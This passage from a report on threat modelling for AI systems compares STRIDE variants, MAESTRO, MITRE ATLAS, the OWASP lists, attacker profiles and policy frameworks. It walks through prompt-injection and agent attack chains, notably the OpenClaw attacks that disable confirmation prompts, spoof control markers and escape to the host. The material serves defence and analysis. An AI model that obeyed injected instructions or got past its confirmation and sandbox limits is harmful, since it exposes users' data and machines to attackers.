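An agent is also hard to draw. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out that it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor. The shape the team chooses determines which questions it asks. If the boiler company draws the hosted model as an external entity because another company runs it, only spoofing and repudiation apply, and the team never asks about disclosure or elevation of privilege. Drawing the model as a process is safer because all six questions then apply.

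### Versions for machine learning

In their 2019 guidance for Microsoft, Marshall and colleagues kept the familiar categories and added new attacks beside them. To let security engineers and data scientists discuss threats without learning each other's jobs, they give each attack on a model a traditional parallel and a severity. They compare an input crafted to produce the attacker's chosen answer to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model, and rate it critical. They compare random noise that only makes the answers wrong to a temporary denial of service, and rate it one step lower. They class attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data as a matter for privacy staff. Privacy specialists have their own checklist, LINDDUN, and *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks of this kind to it.

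The guidance also includes questions for a review meeting, such as how the team would know if someone had poisoned its data and whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model. These questions are still useful, but the guidance predates the term "prompt injection" by almost three years, and most of its examples involve classification models.

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) gives the fuller version of STRIDE-AI, a method the pair first published in 2021. A team using the method checks assets instead of diagram elements, drawing them from every stage of a model's life, from the written requirements and raw data to the deployed model. The team lists what each asset is for and how it could fail, then matches the failures to STRIDE threats. This failure analysis comes from older engineering practice in fields such as aerospace, and it includes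 faults that need no attacker, such as raw data that does not represent the population.

This uncovers assets that a data flow diagram might miss. Developers often hold some examples out of the training data and stop training when the model's errors on them start to rise. Mauri and Damiani warn that changing even one of these examples may end training too early.

They also redefine the six security properties for machine learning. A model is "available" only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from noise, so a model that answers promptly but uselessly has suffered a denial of service. Their definition of confidentiality for training data is more exact. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Take out any one entry *e*, put a random entry *r* in its place, and train a second model, *F′*, on the result:

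f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if an observer can learn no more about *e* from *F* than from *F′*. For a clinic's model, this means including a patient's record must not help an outsider learn anything about that record. A model that answers by finding the most similar training example and repeating its label fails this test completely, because it contains the training set.

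Mauri and Damiani try the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a solar energy company. An attacker could tamper with its training data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Devices at the power stations sign the readings, which rules out false readings, but the company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures do not protect them. A team that treated the data as a single flow might have noted that it was signed and missed the threat to the labels.

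The method suits organisations that train their own models. It would help the boiler company less, because the provider holds most of the assets and Mauri and Damiani's tables don't include prompts or retrieved documents.

### Versions for language models and agents

A different framework with the same name comes from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, who do not cite Mauri and Damiani. They give each letter a meaning specific to AI:

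- Spoofing becomes impersonation of a trusted model, for instance by a fake service that collects people's prompts.
- Tampering becomes poisoning of the data or the model.
- Repudiation becomes the loss of records that would connect an output to its source.
- Information disclosure becomes model inversion, the reconstruction of training data from a model's answers.
- Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.
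- Elevation of privilege becomes alignment bypass, which means getting past the model's safety training.

The last of these puts prompt injection on the list. Other meanings are too narrow to replace the originals, so a team would have to use both lists. For example, "model inversion" does not cover the burglar getting the key box code, because the code comes from a database and not from the training data. Similarly, a forged customer address is not an impersonation of a model.

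Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also have the team mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram. The idea suits a model because its output can vary from one run to the next. But they give no rule for where to draw such a boundary or how to estimate its probability, so for now the mark is only a reminder.

ThreatFinderAI automates part of the work. Drawing tools for ordinary software already do something similar. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*, for example, lists more threats for an unencrypted connection than for an encrypted one. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) added 72 shapes for AI assets. Once the user has drawn the system, ThreatFinderAI identifies its assets and looks up matching threats in three published collections, from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the security organisations OWASP and MITRE. The user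 then filters the results and decides which apply.

In the case study, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters. Three threats remained after filtering for those that affect confidentiality and arise during use. The firm already knew about one, theft from its customer database. The other two were sensitive data leaking through the prompt and sensitive data appearing in the output. The look-up depends mainly on which assets are on the diagram and on the stage of the life cycle, so someone still has to trace the path an attacker would take.

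MAESTRO deals with such paths by dividing an agent system into layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names seven:

1. foundation models
2. data operations, such as databases and vector stores
3. agent frameworks, the software used to build agents
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability, meaning testing and monitoring
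6. security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents

Each layer has its own list of threats. The team works through the lists, looks for attacks that cross layers, then ranks the results and plans its defences. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the machines that run an agent (layer 4) and puts false data in the agent's store (layer 2), which poisons the next version of the model (layer 1).

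Mauri and Damiani classify data poisoning as tampering without difficulty, so Huang's claim that STRIDE lacks the scope for it is too strong. Leath and Huang (2026) make a better argument in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. On an ordinary diagram, engineers fix the trust boundaries when they design the system, but an agent with several tools decides while it is running which boundaries a message will cross. They scanned such an agent with their own tool and found four places where data passed between parts without a check. Each was of medium severity, but together they left a user's input unchecked all the way to the database.

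The layers are less clear in practice than in theory. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, the agent ecosystem, while Leath and Huang put the tools' effects in layer 4, which Huang reserves for infrastructure. Two teams could therefore file the burglar's attack under different layers. That does little harm if both trace the whole path, but it makes their threat models hard to compare. The reference guide *MAESTRO*, based on OWASP's guidance for systems with several agents, treats the layers as a complement to OWASP's list of threats. Bishop Fox expects teams to use MAESTRO and STRIDE together.

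In its 2026 guidance for AI applications, Microsoft tells teams to treat every point where outside data can influence a prompt, a memory or an action as high-risk by default. A team that followed this rule would examine the arrow from the mailbox even if it had never heard of prompt injection. Microsoft also recommends deciding early what the system must never do. The boiler company might decide that the assistant must never email a key box code, and the program around the model could enforce that. But the guidance has no fixed list of threat types, so beyond such rules a team must rely on what its members happen to think of.

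### Ranking the threats

The five parts in the table above produce 20 entries before the team has drawn the other tools. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and says most of them do not matter. Shostack's *The Trouble with Threat Modeling* points out that security also competes with other work for a team's time. The team therefore has to choose which threats to work on.

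Microsoft's early scoring method, DREAD, rates each threat on five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Mauri and Damiani score each criterion from 1 to 10 and take the average. Tampering with the solar company's training data scores 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4, or medium risk. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and use DREAD only for a quick first assessment.

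Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use a simpler rule:

R = L × I

Likelihood (*L*) runs from 1, for attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, to 5, for attacks that almost anyone can carry out with automated tools. Impact (*I*) runs from 1, a negligible loss of quality, to 5, a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12–19 high, 6–11 medium and 5 or less low. (The caption to their scoring chart says "above 20", which would leave only 5 × 5 as critical.)

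With invented estimates, three threats to the email assistant score as follows:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction obtains a key box code | 4 | 5 | 20 | Critical |
| A forged sender changes a customer's contact details | 4 | 4 | 16 | High |
| A flood of emails stops the assistant for a day | 5 | 2 | 10 | Medium |

Suppose someone on the team argues that the provider has trained the model to resist injection, and lowers the likelihood from 4 to 3. Injection's score falls to 15, and the forged sender takes first place. With a likelihood of 2, injection scores 10 and ties with the flood of emails, although injection can lead to a burglary and the flood to late replies. If the team followed Microsoft's advice to set priority by impact alone, injection would stay at the top at any of these likelihoods.

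All such scores can be criticised as guesses expressed as numbers. Multiplying them treats a likelihood of 4 as twice as great as a likelihood of 2, which nothing justifies. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's scale also measures how easy an attack is rather than how often anyone will try it. They admit that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that two analysts may disagree.

Their own case study shows that a score can understate the risk from repeated attacks. They tested a chatbot that read customers' emails, and they scored injection at 4 × 5 = 20. Defences cut the share of attack attempts that worked from 80% to 15%, so they lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2, which reduced the score to 10. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of working, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰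 ≈ 0.80).

More elaborate mathematics still relies on guesswork. Experts using ThreatFinderAI estimate a range of losses and a range for how often they will occur, and the tool then simulates 100,000 outcomes. The law firm's estimate for lost customers was between zero and five events in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs, with 90% confidence. Five events at the highest cost come to 2.5 million francs, but the simulation's "pessimistic" figure, which one outcome in five should exceed, was 2,667,088 francs. That seems higher than the estimates justify, but a reader who saw only this precise result would have no reason to question it.

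von der Assen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks. They defend the exercise as a way to discuss risks and to show how uncertain the experts are. This is the better case for scoring. When one member of the boiler company's team writes 4 and another writes 3, they discover that they disagree about whether the model will resist injection, and they can settle it by sending it hostile emails. Without the numbers, both might have agreed that the risk was "serious" and left it there.

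This works only if the team writes down the reason for each number and does not treat a one-point difference as a finding. The team can change each estimate by one point and see whether the order holds. In the example it does not, so the team should deal with injection and forged senders together. Impact is usually easier to defend than likelihood, because the diagram shows what each tool can reach. Likelihood depends on who would want to attack a boiler company and what they can do, which a data flow diagram does not show.

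## Starting from the attacker: technique catalogues and attacker profiles

Many security analysts begin with the attacker because a team looking for weaknesses can always think of another way for a component to fail, and every new tool adds more. Attackers have limited time, money and skill, and they tend to reuse what has worked before. If most attacks on the boiler company's assistant would use the same few steps, the company can defend well against those steps and leave many theoretical faults unfixed.

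Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps "chokepoint" techniques. Sundar works at MITRE, an American non-profit that does security research for the government and with industry. MITRE's analysts compared four attacks on one agent and found that several techniques recurred: prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to its settings. This overlap partly answers the complaint of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues that defenders who start from a published attack must begin again with the next one. Defenders can reuse their earlier work wherever a new attack combines known techniques.

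An analyst who starts from the attacker needs to know which methods attackers have and which attackers could use them. Technique catalogues list the methods, and attacker profiles describe the skill, money, access, organisation and time an attacker might have.

### MITRE ATLAS

The main technique catalogue for AI is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of methods that intruders use against ordinary computer networks, and MITRE (2023) describes the two as complementary. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

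- A *tactic* is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out.
- A *technique* is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques.
- A *mitigation* is a measure that prevents or detects a technique.
- A *case study* breaks a real or staged attack into the techniques it used.

MITRE arranges the tactics as columns, with each tactic's techniques underneath. For example, an attacker at the "discovery" stage may try to find out which family of models a system uses. The reference page *MITRE ATLAS* lists combining several models as a mitigation for this technique. It adds that one mitigation may counter many techniques and that one technique may have many mitigations.

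In September 2025 MITRE began to record how much evidence there is for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives three levels of maturity:

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: someone has used it effectively in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

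MITRE's 2023 fact sheet describes an early case in the catalogue in which an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of over $77 million.

A team with little time could start with the realized techniques. MITRE itself uses maturity as a stand-in for likelihood, though it is a rough one, because a technique that criminals tried once and gave up would have the same label as one they use every week. Victims also don't report every attack, so a technique in regular criminal use might still be labelled as only demonstrated.

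The ATLAS data file dated 27 May 2026 contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council, a training company, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, probably because it includes sub-techniques in its count of techniques. MITRE now publishes a new version every month, so any count soon goes out of date.

Agents account for much of the recent growth. The May total is 53% higher than in September 2025, when version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques. That version introduced seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. Most of them concern agents, and MITRE developed them with the security company Zenity. They include planting false material in an agent's memory, reading passwords from its settings and using its tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed an older technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". By November there were 84 techniques,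 according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and MITRE added more for agents in February 2026.

That doesn't mean attacks rose by half. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including banks and security firms, that produced over 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. More people were looking for attacks on agents, and MITRE had made it easier for outsiders to submit entries. Companies were also giving agents more to do.

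ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, but attackers also use AI to attack other systems. MITRE has started to add these attacks to ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release adds techniques that target or use AI and covers an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

### One attack, step by step

In early 2026 MITRE's analysts investigated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and that can act without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) reports four attacks on it. In the one dated 1 February, a security researcher showed that one click on a link could give an attacker control of the user's computer within milliseconds. With the names from MITRE's report, the chain looks like this:

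| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a link to the attacker's web page. | Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link |
| The page reaches OpenClaw's gateway on the user's own machine and changes the agent's settings, so that it no longer asks the user to confirm actions. | Defence evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Commands break out of the closed environment in which the agent should run, and reach the computer itself. | Privilege escalation | Escape to Host |

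The page used cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another program that trusts the browser. Here that program was the gateway, which passes commands to the agent. In the chain, the confirmation setting allows the attacker to run commands without the user noticing, though a team that reviewed the setting alone might have thought it a matter of convenience.

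MITRE rated all three techniques as demonstrated and marked their mitigations as "still under investigation". At that point, a defender could use the catalogue to recognise the attack but not to find a remedy. The attack chain suggests one, because the attack would have failed before reaching the agent if the gateway had checked that the request came from the user. Web developers have known how to make that check for many years.

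Two days later, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed another attack that begins with a web page. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model treated the text as a genuine command and called a tool that can run any program. The program it ran then added malicious instructions to the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it orders from a remote server.

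HiddenLayer's attack depends on prompt injection and the one-click attack doesn't use it, but both start from a web page and end with unapproved commands running on the user's machine. Looking for chokepoints like this last step is useful in practice because the owner can reduce the damage from either attack by limiting what the agent can run on the machine, provided the agent can't lift the limit itself.

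In the remaining two cases, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, with passwords for connected services in their settings, and other researchers published a poisoned add-on that recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. All four attacks came from security researchers, and PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* labels the control-page case an exercise. The four demonstrations are weak evidence about which techniques criminals rely on, because researchers often choose targets that are new and popular, while criminals might prefer less interesting but more profitable ones.

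### Sorting attacks by goal, access and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in its 2025 edition, classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

An attacker may have any of four goals: to make the system unusable, make its answers wrong, extract private information or, with generative models, get the system to do things its owner has forbidden. Access means what the attacker can influence, such as the training data, the model itself, the questions put to it or the outside documents it reads. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, through "grey-box", where the attacker knows some of this, to "black-box", where the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

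The burglar who emails the boiler company wants private information, controls one text that the model reads, and knows almost nothing about the model. This profile rules out many attacks, such as poisoning the training data or using the weights to calculate which words would cause an error. If the company switched to a model with public weights, anyone who identified the model could download a copy and practise on it, so the team would have to plan for an attacker with nearly white-box knowledge.

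Unlike ATLAS, the taxonomy doesn't break an attack into a sequence of steps. It is more useful than a case study at the start of an analysis, when the team is deciding which attacks are possible, but less useful for working out how one of them would unfold.

### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes short ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2026) released its current Top 10 for applications built on language models on 3 August 2026. It first published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Invicti, a company that sells security testing, explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the language-model list treats the model as one component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The boiler company's assistant would need both lists.

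| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (too many tools, permissions or too much freedom to act) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (inputs that use up computing power or money) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and other text that users don't see) | 7, under a narrower name |
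| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the stores that retrieve text by meaning) | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling (other software trusts the model's output without checking it) | 5 |

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its leaders built classifiers to sort the incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail. According to Invicti, the practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's September announcement that the evidence had helped "to sharpen how we prioritize risk".

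Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident count alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk, or if companies fixed such flaws without reporting them. The incident data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Database labels could also hide some cases, since the official record of the Copilot Studio flaw lists it as command injection.

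Practitioners, conversely, ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top by incidents, and it ended up seventh. Many voters may have been thinking of chatbots, but a wrong answer does more damage once an agent acts on it. An analyst who begins by asking who would attack the boiler company may also overlook the assistant's wrong safety advice, because that error needs no attacker.

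A risk's place on the list therefore reflects what practitioners worry about, adjusted for what public databases contain and averaged over many kinds of application, not the likelihood of an attack on any one of them. A company whose assistant retrieves no documents can ignore the ninth risk, and a hospital might reasonably put misinformation first. The list works best as a check on a finished threat model, because a team that finds nothing under one of the ten headings should be able to explain why. OWASP's 2026 edition also maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so the team can then look up the matching techniques.

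### Attacker profiles

RAND, an American research organisation, published an influential set of profiles in 2024 for people who might steal a model's weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises its five categories of capability:

1. amateur attempts
2. professional opportunistic efforts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
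5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

RAND describes each category of attacker by its number of people, knowledge, equipment, money and time. An attacker in the second category, for example, is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. RAND matches the categories with five security levels for organisations that hold model weights. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop a crime syndicate but should not expect to stop a determined state. A developer can therefore choose a level by deciding which attackers it needs to stop.

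The categories combine several qualities that don't always go together. Someone with a doctorate in virology may have no money and no skill with computers, and a rich group may contain no scientists. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates six attributes separately:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field in question
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure, such as equipment
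- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each has several tiers, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security, or from other data where that research is thin. Zhang focuses mainly on people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He wants developers to write down a profile before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that nobody can adjust the profile to suit the results.

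Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated. He collected every description of an attacker in the published safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026. Magic gave one of the most exact descriptions: a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft wrote of "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors, terms that Zhang says such policies leave undefined. Anthropic described several kinds of attacker for weapons but none for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described none for either. Several of these policies promise realistic tests, but Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it is meant to represent.

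Most of the developers that describe likely attackers in detail keep their weights private. Companies that publish weights, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not disclosed which attackers they have in mind, even though they can't withdraw a model if they are wrong. Laws that require developers to name attackers could change this.

The number of attempts in a test also depends on the attacker profile. Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. As with repeated injection emails, more tries raise the chance of success. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, five independent attempts give about a 10% chance of success, and 100 give about 87%. Zhang asks which number of attempts better reflects the time and money an attacker has. An evaluator who tries five times may call a model safe when a patient attacker could get what they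 want from it within a day. The attacker would also need to tell a correct answer from the wrong ones, which depends on how much they already know about the field.

### How a profile changes the priorities

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in the protection of its model weights that ten specialists could exploit with several months' work. The developer can leave the flaw for later if it worries only about amateurs, but the flaw is urgent if a foreign intelligence service wants the model, because such a service can easily supply the people and the time. A developer that has already published the weights can ignore the flaw, because anyone can download them.

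In its safety policy, as quoted by Zhang, Google DeepMind similarly reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to steal weights with the skill of RAND's third category. This reasoning supports protecting the weights less strictly against this danger, but only if the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A more capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and the person with few resources would then need no skill in theft.

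Attacker profiles matter for small companies too. When the boiler company's team scored its threats, it gave injection a likelihood of 4 out of 5 without saying who would attempt it. A local burglar wants one address and one key box code, and may need only a trick copied from the internet to get them. For this attacker, the injection path is the most valuable weakness, and limiting lookups per hour wouldn't help because the burglar needs only one.

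A fraud gang in another country has no use for a key box code. It wants thousands of names, addresses and appointment times so that it can send convincing false invoices. An attack that yields one record per email is slow, and a limit on lookups could make it hardly worth the effort. The gang would probably prefer to steal a staff password and copy the whole database. The company would then gain more from securing its staff accounts than from any change to the assistant.

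An intelligence service would normally take no interest in a boiler company unless one of its customers were a minister. The company could reasonably decide that it can't defend against such an attacker and accept the risk for most customers. It could still prevent the assistant from accessing a few sensitive addresses, which should take little effort.

A profile can also mislead a team that chooses it for convenience. The boiler company will be tempted to consider only burglars because they are easier to stop, but it would then miss the gang. Restricting each lookup to the customer who is writing protects against both, so a team should look first for defences that don't depend on guessing the attacker correctly.

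### Do catalogues only look backwards?

Zhang objects that ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what attackers have already done. This suits the investigation of an incident, but a developer about to release a new model cannot rely on a catalogue alone, because future attackers may use abilities that no earlier model had.

The objection applies more to ATT&CK than to ATLAS. A technique can enter ATLAS as "feasible" before any criminal has tried it, and MITRE published its report on OpenClaw only 15 days after the date of the earliest case. But MITRE can't list a technique until someone has discovered it and made it public. If an attacker keeps a new method secret, it will stay out of the catalogue as long as no victim notices and reports it.

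Profiles help because an analyst can write one for an attacker who has never struck. But they don't describe the attacker's method, and they go out of date. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. A profile that correctly rates someone's knowledge as low may therefore be wrong once that person uses a model. The trial tested answers to questions rather than laboratory work, so it doesn't show how far up the tiers such a person would move.

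A catalogue can also give false reassurance about attacks it does list. The centre where Sundar leads research studied the methods of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in defences. One technique may have many variants, and a defender who detects only one of them can still mark the technique as covered. The boiler company could mark prompt injection as covered after installing a filter for suspicious phrases, but the burglar could get past the filter by rewording the email.

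## Starting from the harm: threat frameworks written for policymakers

Lawmakers have to decide which outcomes to prevent and who must act. They can't inspect the lookup tool in every company's email assistant, and a law that named such a tool would be out of date as soon as companies replaced it. A burglary that begins with a leaked key box code is the same harm whatever software leaked it. Starting from the harm also includes people whom a system diagram leaves out, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image made by software she has never used.

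The strongest argument for this approach is that the best place to prevent a harm may be outside the AI system. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, makes this argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft dated 26 July 2026. He argues that nobody can stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can already download capable models and retrain them to remove their refusals. He therefore wants policymakers to concentrate on what the misuse leads to, for example by controlling the ingredients for chemical weapons. An engineer who analysed a chatbot part by part would be unlikely to propose this, because the ingredients aren't part of the chatbot.

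A lawmaker who starts from a harm still has to work back to something a person or organisation can change. Frameworks for policymakers differ in how much they help with that.

### ATHI: actor, technique, harm, impact

Miessler published a map of the AI attack surface in May 2023 and a framework for policymakers on 20 August. The US Congress was then looking for ways to protect people from AI. The public's fears ranged from losing jobs to killer robots and machines that turn everything into paperclips. In *ATHI*, Miessler (2023) warned that without a clear way to discuss these fears, lawmakers might pass laws that failed to address the problem, caused new harm, or both.

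ATHI stands for actor, technique, harm and impact. Each part answers a question that one can put to anybody who is worried about AI. Miessler illustrates it with the poisoning of training data. With invented details, such a case could look like this:

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would do it? | A hostile government |
| Technique | How would they do it? | It publishes false medical advice on web pages that developers collect for training. |
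| Harm | What would happen as a result? | A chatbot repeats the advice to patients. |
| Impact | What effects would that have? | Some patients stop taking medicine they need, and die. |

The four answers also make a sentence, which matters to Miessler because he believes people think in stories. He finds that people respond better to an account of who did what and what it led to than to a 20-page academic paper with plenty of data or a table showing exactly how two things are connected. He cites *The Storytelling Animal*, a book on the subject, and says threat models for ordinary software work for the same reason. In his example, hackers exploit an online shop's weak session management (how a site tracks who is logged in) to steal card details and addresses. Customers lose money, and the company suffers reputational damage and possibly legal trouble.

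Miessler would accept any structure in place of these four parts, as long as it is simple and easy to use, and easy to adjust while staying that way. He suggests that once people have put their concerns in this form, they list them, starting with the impacts, and look at which would be most dangerous to people and society.

### Why ATHI cannot select a remedy

A legislature that wanted to prevent the deaths in the example could require developers to check their training data, require chatbots to refer medical questions to a doctor, or pay for a service that finds and reports false medical pages. All three fit the example equally well, and ATHI gives no reason to prefer one.

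This is partly because none of ATHI's four parts covers the weak component. In the story about the online shop, Miessler does name one, the session management, so a reader knows what the shop should repair.

It also has no place for the party responsible for prevention. The actor in the example is a hostile government, which won't obey another country's law. So the law has to bind someone else, such as the developer, whom the story may not mention.

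ATHI also leaves out likelihood. A lawmaker who followed Miessler's advice to compare concerns by impact would therefore rank the paperclip machine above everyday fraud, however unlikely the machine was. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) separates how often attackers might misuse a technology from how much damage they would do, and argues that the damage depends heavily on who adopts it. Phishing, for instance, attracts everyone from opportunistic criminals to governments. Considering both frequency and impact, the paper suggests that language models' skill at writing may change the threat less than tests of the models alone would imply.

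Finally, some harms have no actor in ATHI's sense. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that analysis from the attacker's side fails when no particular malicious person causes the harm, and gives mass unemployment as an example. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find faults, uses terms close to Miessler's. Its *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) includes an actor, a technique and an impact in its description of a threat, but the actor may be an ordinary chatbot user who means no harm. ATHI could cover accidents in the same way. Mass unemployment would still be difficult to fit into ATHI, because it would result from thousands of employers each making a lawful decision.

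A lawmaker who begins with ATHI needs a second exercise before choosing a remedy, because someone can answer its four questions fluently without judging how likely the harm is or who is responsible for it. Miessler could reasonably reply that ATHI is for the conversation before anyone drafts a law, and that he expects people to change it. Someone who can only say that AI is frightening isn't ready to propose a law, and trying to answer the four questions would make that clear in a few minutes. Miessler also invites people to add categories, and even another step between technique and harm or between harm and impact, but an extra step would lengthen the account without supplying either judgement.

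Few people seem to have accepted Miessler's invitation to help develop ATHI. He created a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, so that others could add actors, techniques, harms and impacts. Good First Issue's *danielmiessler repositories*, an index of his projects, dates the last change to 21 August 2023, one day after he announced the framework. The repository had 63 stars, which users give to projects they like, and 7 forks, which are copies others make to work on. By comparison, Fabric, his collection of prompts for AI models, had more than 31,000 stars. A legislator's assistant could have used the four questions in a meeting without leaving a trace on GitHub, but there is no public sign that ATHI has shaped a law.

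### Primers that start from the attack

Other writers have produced primers meant to teach policymakers enough about the technology to judge for themselves. What policymakers learn from such a primer depends on the unit it uses to divide the subject.

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) sorts attacks on machine learning models by whether they make a model err, leak information or stop working, and by the stage at which they occur, from data collection to use. Lohn wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, two years before ChatGPT was released.

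Lohn shows how little work such an attack can take. A common image recognition program classified a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building with towers, as a castle with 85.8% confidence. After small changes that people would hardly notice, it classified the picture as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Lohn's team made many versions of the attack in one afternoon, each with 20 lines of code or fewer. But they had an exact copy of the target model, and Lohn says that forcing one particular mistake is harder without it. He also warns that such weaknesses are hard to repair, more like hardware faults than ordinary software bugs.

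A policymaker can't judge how much to worry from the attack alone. A car whose camera misreads a stop sign may still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic, and few people have much reason to attack a film recommendation service. Lohn therefore trusts backup components and human oversight more than repairs to the model, and leaves policymakers to decide, case by case, whether the benefits of using machine learning outweigh the risks. He also considers whether the United States should attack other countries' AI, a question only a government would ask. He concludes that the benefits often do not outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a country that relies heavily on AI has much to lose if such attacks become normal.

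*Safeguarding AI*, a shorter primer by Fatima for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, also breaks threats down by type of attack, but groups the attacks mainly by how much access the attacker has to the model. Fatima considers black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, more relevant than white-box ones because outsiders rarely gain full access to a company's commercial model.

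That judgement is fair for hosted models but not for models with public weights. Fatima also suggests that large models trained on varied data may be less prone to poisoning, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues make this doubtful.

Most of Fatima's remedies are for the organisations that build AI, such as considering security from the start of a design, cleaning training data, and using MITRE's ATLAS to find exposed interfaces. Government's main task is to provide resources and frameworks, including help for small companies that can't afford strong defences. Fatima sets aside uncontrolled superintelligence as speculative and warns that excessive precaution would hold back innovation. A lawmaker may agree, but Fatima's choice to list attacks on models already excludes harm done by a model that works as intended.

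### Rescorla's five parties

Rescorla's draft divides the subject by the parties involved and what each could do to the others. Before examining a system's security, he writes, one needs to describe who might attack it, what they can do and what they want. With AI this is difficult because the system depends on several parties who have no particular reason to trust one another:

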